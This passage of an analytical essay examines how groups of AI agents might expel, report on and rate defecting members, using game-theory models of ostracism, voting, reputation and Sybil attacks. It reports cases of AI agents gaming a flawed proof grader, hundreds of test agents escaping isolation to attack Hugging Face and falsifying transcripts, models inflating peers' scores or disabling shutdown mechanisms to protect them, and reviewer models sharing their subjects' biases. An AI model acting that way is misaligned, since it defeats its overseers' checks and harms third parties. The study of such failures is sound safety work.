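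The games also can't show whether the power to expel helps, because every game includes exile. Werewolves are supposed to deceive the villagers whatever the penalty, so the threat of exile may change how they hide but not which side they are on.

SentinelNet, the detector that agents used to block low-scoring members of a debate, comes closer to a practical test of removal. But blocking a member is less than full expulsion, and membership gave the agents no payoff that they could lose.

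The debate experiments therefore don't test deterrence, since blocking can help only by keeping bad messages out. In the student groups, most of the benefit came from members who contributed more to avoid expulsion. A test of deterrence would need language-model agents that value their place in the group and know that they could lose it. It would also need matching groups without the power to expel, and records with known error rates, so that researchers could count both the healthy agents and the defectors expelled.

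## Whether members report and vote truthfully

In the laboratory experiments with voting, everyone saw an accurate record of what each member had contributed. Elsewhere, often only the victim knows about a defection, and the group can't expel anyone until the victim reports it. Members then vote based on reports, some of which may be false.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a victim can have a selfish reason to stay silent. Its example has three members, Ann, Bob and Carol, and each pair meets at random times. When two members meet, each chooses an effort a, which costs it a² and gives the other a + a². If both choose the same effort, each earns a. A member that makes no effort while its partner chooses a earns a + a².

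Each pair meets λ times a month on average, and members discount the future at a rate of r per month. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, all future meetings with one partner are worth λa/r, or 5a. The third member doesn't see these meetings and knows only what the other two reveal about them.

Suppose first that each pair enforces cooperation on its own. At effort a, cheating brings a member an extra a² now but ends its partner's cooperation, which was worth 5a. Cooperation therefore survives only if a² is at most 5a, so the highest effort a pair can sustain is 5.

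If the third member learned about every meeting automatically, a member who cheated one partner would lose both relationships, worth 10a together. The highest sustainable effort would then be 10. Each member has one meeting a month on average, so its monthly earnings would also double from 5 to 10.

In the model, however, members can hide a meeting, but they can't invent one or alter what happened in it. Hiding a meeting helps Ann a little if she cheats Bob, because she may meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her too. Even if Bob always reported the truth, that risk would lower the sustainable effort from 10 to about 6.6.

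But Bob may not want to report it. Suppose he meets Carol, who has heard nothing. If he tells her, they expel Ann for good. After that, only their own relationship keeps them from cheating, so they can sustain an effort of at most 5. Bob earns 5 now and 25 from later meetings, for a total of 30.

If Bob says nothing, Carol still puts in the usual effort, a, and Bob can do nothing and take a + a². He loses Carol's cooperation afterwards, but telling the truth is at least as good for him only if

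a + a² ≤ 30, that is, if a ≤ 5

Ann's victim would get about 50 by hiding her guilt at an effort of 6.6, and 110 at an effort of 10. Victims therefore report honestly only when the effort is no higher than pairs could sustain without any reports.

Ann was one of the two people who could punish Bob for cheating. Once she has gone, he has less to lose by cheating, and he is better off if Carol doesn't find that out. He isn't protecting Ann or afraid of her.

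Ali and Miller prove that the same limit applies to any group of three or more. If members expel cheats permanently and are supposed to tell each other everything, no member can expect to earn more than if each pair enforced cooperation alone. Their proof uses the case of a member whom everyone except one partner has cheated. Like Bob, that member has only one relationship left.

In a group of 100, this means a member with 98 cheats among its partners, which will hardly ever happen. The theorem still applies because the rule requires members to tell the truth even in that case. A large group whose members are honest except in such extreme cases might do better than the theorem allows. But Bob's motive is present in a weaker form whenever an expulsion leaves the victim with less to lose.

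### How readmission restores the motive

Bob again has a reason to report Ann if she can come back. Ali and Miller replace permanent expulsion with a suspension of random length, and the remaining members keep their effort at the same level while someone is away. Bob then loses nothing by telling Carol about Ann. If he cheats Carol instead, he will be suspended too, and he may still be suspended when Ann returns.

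The hardest case is when only two members are in good standing. Suppose two of four members are suspended, and suspensions last 50 months on average. If Bob cheats Carol, he loses her cooperation until he returns, along with whatever he would have earned from the other two if they return before him. These losses come to about 5.36a, compared with 5a under permanent expulsion, so Bob and Carol can sustain an effort of about 5.36. This calculation leaves out anything Bob could gain by cheating a returning member who hasn't heard that he cheated Carol.

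The same calculation shows why the solution has conditions:

| Rule | What Bob loses by cheating Carol |
|---|---|
| Permanent expulsion | 5a |
| Four members, each with its own return date | 5.36a |
| Three members, each with its own return date | 4.76a |
| Four members, all returning on the same date | 4.17a |

With three members, Bob has only one absent partner to look forward to, and this doesn't make up for the fact that his own punishment will end. If everyone returns on the same date, nobody comes back while Bob is still waiting, so he misses nothing except Carol. Ali and Miller prove that suspension does better than permanent expulsion if members have separate return dates and

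r < 2λ(n − 3)

where n is the number of members. At the rates in the example, four members are enough. Three members never satisfy the condition, however patient they are.

The improvement in the example is small, and Ali and Miller also call the gains from choosing the best length of suspension modest. They see more promise in making a returning member work for a while as its partner rests. For three members, they construct a version in which the offender's loss from this work exactly equals its gain from readmission. They found this version hard to extend to larger groups, because members may not agree on who is guilty.

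### Meetings that members can't hide

Permanent expulsion works again if everyone can see when two members meet. Bob can no longer pretend that his last meeting with Ann didn't happen. He would prove that it went well if he could, so Carol can treat his silence as bad news. Ali and Miller suggest that members could sign and date a statement before each meeting and send it to a public register.

This works only if members can also prove what happened at the meeting. If the register proves only that they met, Ann and Bob will each claim that they both worked, since neither wants Carol to know the truth. Questioning them at the same time doesn't solve the problem, because each has a reason to confess only if the other does.

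A developer that records everything its AI agents do has something close to automatic reports, so it doesn't depend on any agent's willingness to accuse another. Groups whose members have different owners rarely have such a record and must rely on what members choose to disclose.

### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

Some AI agents report each other without being told to. Google DeepMind described such a case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). The details here come from two accounts of that paper, Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026) and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

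The researchers gave 100 agents running the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof the grading program accepted. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that cheats would get no credit.

After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems. One of them then discovered that the grader would accept certain false proofs. Its submissions went into the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the other 34 problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

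| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs |

Of the 38 agents that responded to the flaw, 24 (63 percent) objected. Unlike Bob, they had a competitive reason to expose false proofs. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so every false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. The same rule also pushed some agents toward cheating. These converts saw cheats take problem after problem without penalty, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff.

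The objectors tried almost every option they had. One audited the library, privately told three others that the proofs were worthless, demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and stopped work in protest. Another confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it, posted a public warning and then quit. A third asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

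None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever submitted it. They sent formal complaints to a feedback channel that they believed reached the organisers directly, but nobody was reading it during the run.

A complaint was also not a reliable sign of a healthy member, because at least two of the agents that cheated sent the organisers proposals for fixing the flaw. These agents may have wanted to stop a race they felt forced to join, or to look cooperative in case somebody was checking.

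One objector guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test the agents' honesty. If it acted on that guess, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do unobserved, just as contributions under threat of exclusion were a poor guide to later behaviour. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, so a fluke is unlikely. But every agent ran on the same model, and agents on other models might divide quite differently.

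### A group in which almost everyone joined

Very few agents held back in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined messages and private reasoning from the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer security skills and intended to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these later took part in the attack.

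Many of the other 500 were not active on the board when the attack took place, so their failure to join does not show that they refused. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in.

Agents often joined the attack despite recognizing in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Some also asked themselves whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts very rarely changed what they did. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen access but avoided actions that could shut down Hugging Face's machines, because it considered the ethical risk too great.

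Many agents joined in on OpenAI's message board, while most of the agents that responded to the flaw in DeepMind's swarm objected. This is because the two groups formed differently. DeepMind put all 100 agents in one group from the start, whereas the agents that found OpenAI's board usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. The board therefore collected agents that were willing to break the rules, and its members are not a fair sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started.

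The incentives also differed. In DeepMind's swarm, one agent's cheating harmed the others. On the message board, the agents hoped to learn how the test was scored, which would have helped all of them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scoring, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. These counts come from AI analysts whose work the investigators had no time to check closely.

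The agents were also very loyal to each other. Some made the sacrifices described earlier for their peers, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. If the group's shared goal is the success of the agents on the board, these agents were exemplary members and the one that stayed out was the defector, but OpenAI and Hugging Face would judge them the opposite way.

### What a majority can decide

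In DeepMind's swarm, the outcome of a vote to expel the cheats might have depended on the voting rule. Suppose the 24 objectors voted for expulsion, the 14 cheats voted against it, and the 62 unaware agents didn't vote. The motion would have failed under a rule like the one in the Brown University experiment, which required votes from at least half of the group. It would have passed with a simple majority of votes cast, but not with a two-thirds majority, since 24 of 38 is 63 percent.

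The objectors could therefore have helped most by informing the other 62. They had less than half an hour to do so before all the problems were gone, so the group would also have needed a way to freeze the library while it deliberated.

If most members are defectors, no way of counting the votes will help. Suppose a group has 60 defectors and 40 healthy members, and each side accuses the other. The votes would be identical if the 60 were healthy and the 40 were defectors. A rule that correctly expels the 40 defectors in the second case would also expel the 40 healthy members in the first.

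Leaving the decision to a small jury chosen at random makes less difference than one might hope. The table gives the chance, in percent, that healthy members are in the majority among the voters, for a large group:

| Share of defectors in the group | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 | Everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 40% | 68 | 79 | 100 |
| 60% | 32 | 21 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0 |

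A small jury gives healthy members some chance when they are outnumbered, but it is still more likely to side with the defectors. It reduces healthy members' chances when they are in the majority.

A single objector can prevail against a hostile majority if it has evidence that an independent party can check. For example, anyone who knows the flaw in a false proof can demonstrate it, and the demonstration is just as convincing if 99 agents vote that the proof is sound. But someone outside the majority has to examine the evidence and be able to act on it, and the objectors in DeepMind's swarm had no such reviewer.

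Another option is to let any member block an action. The agents on OpenAI's message board developed this custom themselves, announcing plans so that others could veto them. One agent asked for consent to email an outside researcher for access to data, and ethical concerns stopped the plan. Another allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead.

A veto can prevent harmful actions even when most members favour them, as long as one objector is present and has time to respond. A veto does not work for expulsion, because a defector can veto its own removal. If any member could expel any other, a single saboteur could expel everyone else.

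Members also need to know who is voting. On the message board, any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to accidentally impersonating another. At least 19 agents then began publishing cryptographic keys, which let others check that messages with the same name came from the same sender. This prevents a member from voting in another's name, but not from creating several keys and voting several times. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

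Anderson points out that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. For instance, even if each member would accept correction from a human, the group might still be hard for any human to correct, because another member takes over the work when one stops.

### Reviewers that protect their peers

Members can also undermine a review for reasons other than self-interest. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested whether AI models would protect another model they had to evaluate.

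In one scenario, a model scored another AI agent's work and wrote a report on it. Company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold, which was 80 or 90 depending on the test. The researchers chose work that deserved a score below the threshold, so the model could prevent the shutdown by inflating the score.

Some models misrepresented their peers' performance. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro showed all four kinds of misconduct in the study, including inflated evaluation. The most striking rates in the coverage are for other behaviour, so we can learn little from them about how often a model would inflate a score. For example, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a good working history with the other agent.

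Nobody had asked the models to protect anyone. Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds* describes the prompts as simple and straightforward, and Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that they didn't stress the importance of completing the assigned task. This makes it less likely that the models interfered because they saw the shutdown as an obstacle to their goal, but it doesn't establish their motive. A model might protect a peer out of something like loyalty, or because it imitates stories in which machines protect each other.

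Models also differ in how they handle shutdown decisions. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, which tested four models, some worked around the instructions, some refused openly and some complied. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in particular sometimes refused the task because they considered it unethical to shut down another model.

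An open refusal obstructs the review, but the group knows it needs another reviewer. An inflated score is worse because it looks like any other score. A small lie can be enough, since an agent that deserves 78 needs only two extra points to survive when the threshold is 80.

Panels give some protection against biased reviewers. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority, and an honest reviewer misses 10 percent of defectors and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy members. A biased reviewer always protects its friends and always accuses its enemies. If the honest reviewers' errors are independent, the panel makes the following mistakes:

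| Biased reviewers on the panel | Clears a defector they protect | Flags a healthy member they accuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 19% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

A panel of three with one biased reviewer does about as badly as a single honest reviewer, or worse, and two biased reviewers control the outcome. Three copies of the same model may well share a bias, so a panel of them offers much less protection than it appears to.

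The investigation of the Hugging Face attack faced this difficulty. There was far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on that model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but they couldn't rule it out.

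The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

A reviewer has less reason to protect a peer by changing its score if the group hides the threshold, the identity of the agent under review and what will happen to a low scorer. This fails if the reviewer guesses the purpose of the exercise, and an agent that has worked with another for weeks may recognise its style.

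### False accusations

Ali and Miller deliberately rule out invented accusations by assuming that members can stay silent but not lie. This strengthens their result about permanent expulsion, because the ability to lie would only give members more ways to avoid honest reporting. It also means that their solution requires some proof of past cheating. Otherwise, a member that has cheated several others could invent an earlier victim and mislead the real first victim about who should spread the news.

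Members who can lie may accuse others for gain. In the earlier example, a group of four expelled a member just before sharing the pot, and each of the other three gained 10.7 tokens. A gain like this gives members a motive to invent a charge.

If an accusation leads to an independent review, a modest penalty for failed accusations is enough to remove this motive. If the review has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a false accusation earns the accuser 0.53 tokens on average. Fining the accuser 0.57 tokens whenever the review clears the accused makes false accusations unprofitable.

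If the members themselves decide by majority vote, the fine has no effect. All three gain from the expulsion, so they can uphold the false charge without any evidence, and nobody is fined for making it. This doesn't require a majority of defectors beforehand, because the prospect of a larger share can lead cooperating members to support the false charge.

### Rewards for informers

The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm reported without being promised a reward, so a group that wants more reports could start by making sure someone reads them. If members gain by staying silent, as Bob does, the group may also have to reward reporting.

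In Ali and Miller's example, Carol could reward Bob for telling her about Ann. At an effort of 6, hiding the truth is worth 42 to Bob and telling it is worth 30, so he needs a reward of at least 12. Carol would be willing to give him that much, since her relationship with Bob is worth 30 to her after Ann has gone. At an effort of 10, he would need 80, and Carol would rather end the relationship than give him that. Rewards from other members can therefore raise cooperation somewhat above the level that pairs sustain alone, but not to the level possible when reports are automatic. Ali and Miller prove a general limit of this kind on rewards under permanent expulsion.

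An outsider such as a developer could pay more, but a large reward attracts bad accusations as well as good ones. Suppose an accuser receives 10 tokens if an independent review flags the accused and loses 1 token if it doesn't, and the review has the error rates used above. An accuser that knows the accused is a defector expects to gain 8.9 tokens, and one that knows the accused is healthy expects to lose 0.45.

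Most accusers aren't certain, though. If the accuser believes that the accused is a defector with probability p, it expects the review to flag the accused with probability 0.05 + 0.85p. Accusing pays if

10 × (0.05 + 0.85p) > 1 × (0.95 − 0.85p), that is, if p > 4.8%

In a group where 2 percent of members are defectors, even a slight suspicion would be enough to prompt an accusation. Each accusation leads to another review, and as the section on wrongful expulsion showed, repeated reviews with these error rates gradually remove members from a healthy group.

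The group can raise the fine to discourage weak accusations. The fine has to be about 9 tokens for accusing to be worthwhile only when the accused is more likely than not to be a defector. A fine that high also deters some good reports, because a member with few tokens may not risk 9 of them even when it is fairly sure.

Rewards can also encourage offences that would not otherwise have happened. A member that is about to leave the group has little to lose from expulsion, so it could agree to cheat a friend openly, let the friend report it and split the reward. The evidence would be real, so the review would correctly find that the member had cheated. The group can discourage this by keeping the reward below what a departing member still stands to lose, such as a deposit returned only to members that leave in good standing.

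## Reputation, and members who return under a new name

A group can add a report about a member to that member's reputation instead of voting on expulsion. The member's reputation then determines how much work, help or access it gets. Reputation systems differ in what they record, how they combine reports from different members, and how a member's score changes its treatment.

### Combining reports into one score

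On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other after each trade. The company kept the records, and a member's reputation was the sum of its ratings over the last six months. Early file-sharing networks had no company to keep such records, and malicious members answered requests with fake or damaged files. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina describe a way for members to calculate reputations themselves.

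Each member counts its good downloads from every other member and subtracts the bad ones. A negative tally counts as zero. The member then divides its positive tallies by their sum, so everyone has the same total amount of trust to give out and nobody gains influence by giving a friend an enormous rating. Suppose A and B are healthy and C is a defector:

| Rater | Downloads from A | Downloads from B | Downloads from C | Where the rater's trust goes |
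|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 good, 1 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | 80% to B, 20% to C |
| B | 6 good, 0 bad | – | 1 good, 3 bad | 100% to A |
| C | 1 good, 2 bad | 0 good, 2 bad | – | 100% to A, by default |

C claims to have had bad downloads from both other members, so it has no positive tally for either. The algorithm then gives C's trust to the members the designers trusted from the start, here only A.

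A member's score is the trust it receives from the others, weighted by their own scores. The algorithm also reserves a fixed fraction of all trust for the members trusted from the start. If that fraction is 0.4, the scores have to satisfy

A = 0.4 + 0.6 × (B + C)

B = 0.6 × 0.8 × A

C = 0.6 × 0.2 × A

The algorithm starts by assigning all the trust to A and recalculates until the scores stop changing, at 0.625 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.075 for C. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores stopped changing in fewer than ten repetitions.

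When several members offer a file, the downloader picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, so it would choose B over C 80 percent of the time. Always choosing the member with the highest score would overload that member. In 10 percent of cases, the downloader instead picks a member with a score of zero, which gives newcomers a chance to earn trust.

C's complaints withheld trust from A and B but did them no other harm. This gives some protection against false accusations, but it also makes true complaints weak. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation doesn't distinguish a member that has repeatedly cheated B from one that B has never dealt with.

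### Why some members need trust from the start

Now suppose that B and C are accomplices that give good ratings only to each other. The result depends on A's experience and on whether the designers trusted A from the start:

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers trusted A, and both accomplices have served it badly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Designers trusted A, but B has served it well | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
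| Designers trusted nobody, and A splits its trust equally among all three | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without starting trust, the accomplices keep any trust that reaches them and eventually hold all of it. In the second case, B needs only a positive tally with A to receive all of A's trust, because A has nobody else to praise. In a larger network, B would have to share that trust with healthy members. Giving starting trust to an accomplice by mistake favours the attackers, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest giving it to very few members, such as the network's own designers.

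In the simulations, when 40 percent of members colluded in this way, about 87 percent of downloads were fake without reputations and about 10 percent with them. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest members' mistakes. The colluders did better when they also served some good files. When 20 of 73 members colluded and served good files half the time, 28 percent of downloads were fake.

Attackers did better still when they divided the work. Some served only good files and gave all the trust they could to accomplices, which served only fakes. Together they had to serve about 400 good files to get 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker served both kinds. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) also found that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack by two cooperating kinds of malicious members. EigenTrust is based on the assumption that members who provide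 good files also give honest ratings, which is not true of these attackers.

A saboteur may not need accomplices. If it sends a virus once in 100 requests and good files the rest of the time, its tally of good files minus bad ones is still 98. Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust doesn't address this threat, since it reduces the number of bad files but doesn't eliminate them.

### Helping members in good standing

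Reputation can also sustain cooperation between members that may never meet again. In indirect reciprocity, members keep a good reputation by helping others who have one. The usual model is a donation game, in which one member, the donor, can give up some of its own payoff to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit. For example, the donor gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 5.

Suppose there is a public record that labels every member good or bad, and healthy members help only those labelled good. The record needs a rule for updating the donor's label. Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016), in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, compare three:

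| What the donor does | SCORING | MILD | STERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good member | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good member | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad member | Bad | Good | Good |
| Helps a bad member | Good | Good | Bad |

Suppose everyone is healthy but the record mistakenly labels Dan bad. Emma refuses to help him, and because SCORING counts every refusal as bad, she gets a bad label too. Finn then refuses to help Emma and gets one as well. Dan can restore his label by helping someone, but members are recipients as often as they are donors, so on average each bad label creates another before it disappears.

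New mistakes keep producing more of these labels. Under SCORING, a donor's new label matches the recipient's unless there is a mistake, so in the long run half the members have bad labels, however rare mistakes are. Emma could protect her reputation by helping Dan anyway, but if everyone did that, defectors would get help too. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes earlier research showing that this kind of rule doesn't keep cooperation stable when members make mistakes.

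Under MILD and STERN, Emma's refusal leaves her label good, so the mistake affects only Dan. He restores his label the next time he is a donor, and until then he misses one donation on average, worth 5. If the record mislabels 1 percent of donors, about 99 percent of healthy members have good labels at any time.

Excusing such refusals also helps defectors, because a defector that refuses a member with a bad label gets a good label. If 20 percent of members always refuse and the record makes no mistakes, they have good labels about 17 percent of the time. If 60 percent always refuse, this rises to 38 percent, because defectors more often meet members with bad labels.

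### When members disagree about who is good

A public record may be wrong about Dan, but everyone uses the same label for him. The problem is harder when members form their own opinions. If only Emma thinks Dan is bad, the others see her refuse to help someone they consider good and conclude that she is bad. They then refuse to help her, and since she considers herself good, she may start to think badly of them. Under STERN, she also thinks badly of anyone who helps Dan.

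*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) studied how far such disagreements spread. It tested the "leading eight", eight rules that can sustain cooperation when labels are public. They include MILD and STERN, under the names simple standing and stern judging.

In simulated populations of 50, members saw 90 percent of the interactions between others and misread 5 percent of what they saw. Helping cost 1 and gave the recipient 5. Each rule competed with two simple strategies, always helping and always refusing, and members tended to copy whoever earned more. The table gives the share of time that members used each strategy, in percent, for the five rules with established names:

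| Rule in the competition | Used the rule | Always refused | Always helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Staying | 24.4 | 70.1 | 5.5 |
| Simple standing (MILD) | 0.5 | 99.4 | 0.1 |
| Stern judging (STERN) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Judging | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Members that used judging came to consider everyone bad and never helped, so its result is worse than it looks. Simple standing failed largely because defectors got good labels by refusing to help each other. In another simulation, where a third of the population always refused to help, members using the four rules that allow this had a good opinion of those defectors 31 to 50 percent of the time.

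Consistent standing avoids this by requiring two bad members to help each other, but cooperation still rarely exceeded 65 percent when that rule was common. Some rules always recovered from a single disagreement if there were no further errors, but stern judging and judging were the least likely to recover and took the longest.

One response is to use finer scores. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), members help anyone whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 5 and the threshold is 3. If Emma misreads one of Dan's actions and lowers his score from 5 to 4, she still helps him, so the others have no reason to think badly of her. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* studies another kind of tolerance, in which members sometimes act or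 judge generously.

However, tolerance makes cooperation harder to sustain. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* uses reputations that can take any value. It finds that when reputations respond less to what members do, the benefit of help must be larger relative to its cost for cooperation to remain stable.

Another response is for members to share one assessment of each member. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, work out which rules are stable when assessments are public, even if errors occur. When members share an assessment, one false label misleads all of them at once, but they don't come into conflict with each other over it.

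### Who pays for the monitoring

Members can use a shared record without contributing to the work of collecting its information, so monitoring creates its own free-rider problem. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, specialised monitors charge a fee only to members that use their labels.

Watching costs the monitor money, so it has an incentive to invent labels. In the model, a monitor that didn't watch an interaction labels members good or bad at random, in the usual proportions. If 90 percent of members are good, these invented labels are right 82 percent of the time, but they are useless for finding defectors because a bad member is as likely to be labeled good as anyone else.

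Members discipline the monitors by voting for the one whose users earn more, and the less popular monitor copies the other. Under MILD and STERN, this can sustain both cooperation and honest monitoring if enough members use the labels at the start and members are quicker to switch monitors than to give up conditional cooperation. Under SCORING, it fails even if everyone uses the labels at first.

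MILD achieved more cooperation than STERN with less monitoring. Under STERN, monitors had to watch nearly everything, because two monitors that disagreed about one member would soon disagree about those who helped it. But STERN won when the two rules competed, because users of the MILD monitor helped users of the STERN monitor more than those users helped them. Competition between monitors can therefore select the rule that is worse for the group.

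The model has only two monitors, and neither can take bribes. If monitors could take bribes, a defector might pay one for a good label, and users might not notice that they were earning less as long as false labels were rare.

### The price of a free name

A bad reputation deters defection only if it stays with the member. On the internet, members can often escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. After the group chased her out, she appeared in other groups with new stories.

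Their model shows how honest newcomers lose out when members can change names freely. Members meet at random in pairs and either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, neither earns anything. A member's record is public, but anyone can take a new name between rounds.

Suppose that 10 percent of members leave each round and the same number join. If veterans always cooperated with newcomers, a member could defect every round under a new name and earn 2 instead of 1. The group can prevent this by requiring newcomers to cooperate with veterans, while veterans defect against newcomers with probability q.

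A newcomer in a large group meets a veteran 90 percent of the time, and a defection costs it 2, so it earns 1 − 1.8q on average in its first round. A veteran meets a newcomer 10 percent of the time and gains 1 by defecting, so it earns 1 + 0.1q. Starting again therefore costs a veteran 1.9q. If it defects against another veteran, it gains 1 immediately and has a 90 percent chance of still being there next round to pay this cost. The dues deter it if

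0.9 × 1.9q ≥ 1, that is, if q ≥ 0.585

At that level, a newcomer loses a little in its first round, and a veteran earns about 1.06 a round. Honest newcomers pay the same dues as defectors who return under new names, because other members can't tell them apart. Honest newcomers recover about half of the loss by collecting dues from later newcomers.

If a fraction α of members leaves each round, the average payoff is

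1 − α / (2 − α)

Here α is turnover, not the false-positive rate. At a turnover of 10 percent, the average payoff is 0.947 instead of 1, and at 20 percent it is 0.889. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when names are free and mistakes are rare but unavoidable, no equilibrium in a large group can give a significantly higher average payoff.

A large group that follows the seemingly fairer rule of distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected will still distrust them almost always. If each member of a group of 1,000 makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, almost every round will have at least one apparent defection.

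Dues also stop working when members don't stay long enough. If more than about 38 percent leave each round, the average member stays for less than 2.6 rounds. Starting again under a new name is then too small a setback to deter defection, even if veterans always defect against newcomers. An AI agent that exists for a single task is an extreme case, because it has no later rounds in which veterans could defect against it.

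The same problem limits expulsion. If an expelled member can return immediately under a new name, it is no worse off than any other newcomer. Charging newcomers a fee or deposit would make returning more expensive, but an amount large enough to deter rich members may keep poor ones out.

Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once for a given community. A trusted intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members can then keep their real names secret and still treat certified newcomers well, because a defector can't get a second certificate.

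### One party with many names

A whitewasher uses new names one after another, but an attacker can also use many at once. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack, and his paper *The Sybil Attack* shows why a large group without a central authority can't reliably prevent it.

The group might ask each applicant to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. This limits how many names an attacker can hold, but an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 50 members. The group also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same computer and collect any number of names.

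Accepting applicants that existing members vouch for doesn't solve the problem either. If an applicant needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker that has ten names can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with only the computing power of an ordinary member can get extra names if honest members test applicants at different times. With 100 honest members, it can present a different name to each of ten groups of ten and end up with ten names.

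*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes from Douceur's proof that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack. It adds that Douceur offers no method for the hard part, making sure each party gets exactly one certificate.

False names can damage a reputation system even if none of them earns any trust. EigenTrust reserves 10 percent of requests for members with a score of zero. If ten honest newcomers share these equally, each gets 1 percent of all requests. If an attacker adds 990 names, each honest newcomer gets 0.01 percent and has little chance to earn a reputation. The attacker gets nearly all of the reserved requests and can abandon each name after sending one fake file.

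Votes are equally vulnerable. In a group with 40 honest members, an attacker with 41 names has a majority, even if it has to sign every vote with a separate cryptographic key.

### Replacing an AI agent with a copy

A developer can expel one instance of an AI model and start another in seconds. The replacement has a clean record, but it runs on the same model and may have the same tendencies. This has much the same effect as whitewashing, even if the agent didn't intend it.

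Anderson argues that failures can be highly correlated across instances, so when one instance becomes misaligned in a certain context, others are likely to become misaligned too. He also argues that any process that removes swarms of agents favours the swarms with the most persistent goals. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had cleared the agents' original message board without detecting it, but the agents eventually set it up again.

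Accounts are a poor substitute for identifiers because agents can share them. Anderson also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of the model Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The record of such an account combines the actions of several agents.

An identifier for an AI agent therefore has to specify what the reputation belongs to, and each choice has a cost:

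| The record follows | What happens when a copy replaces the agent | Who may suffer unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | The record disappears | New copies, if others distrust all newcomers |
| The model | The record remains | Copies with different instructions that behave well |
| The operator | The record remains unless the operator gets a new name | The operator's other agents |

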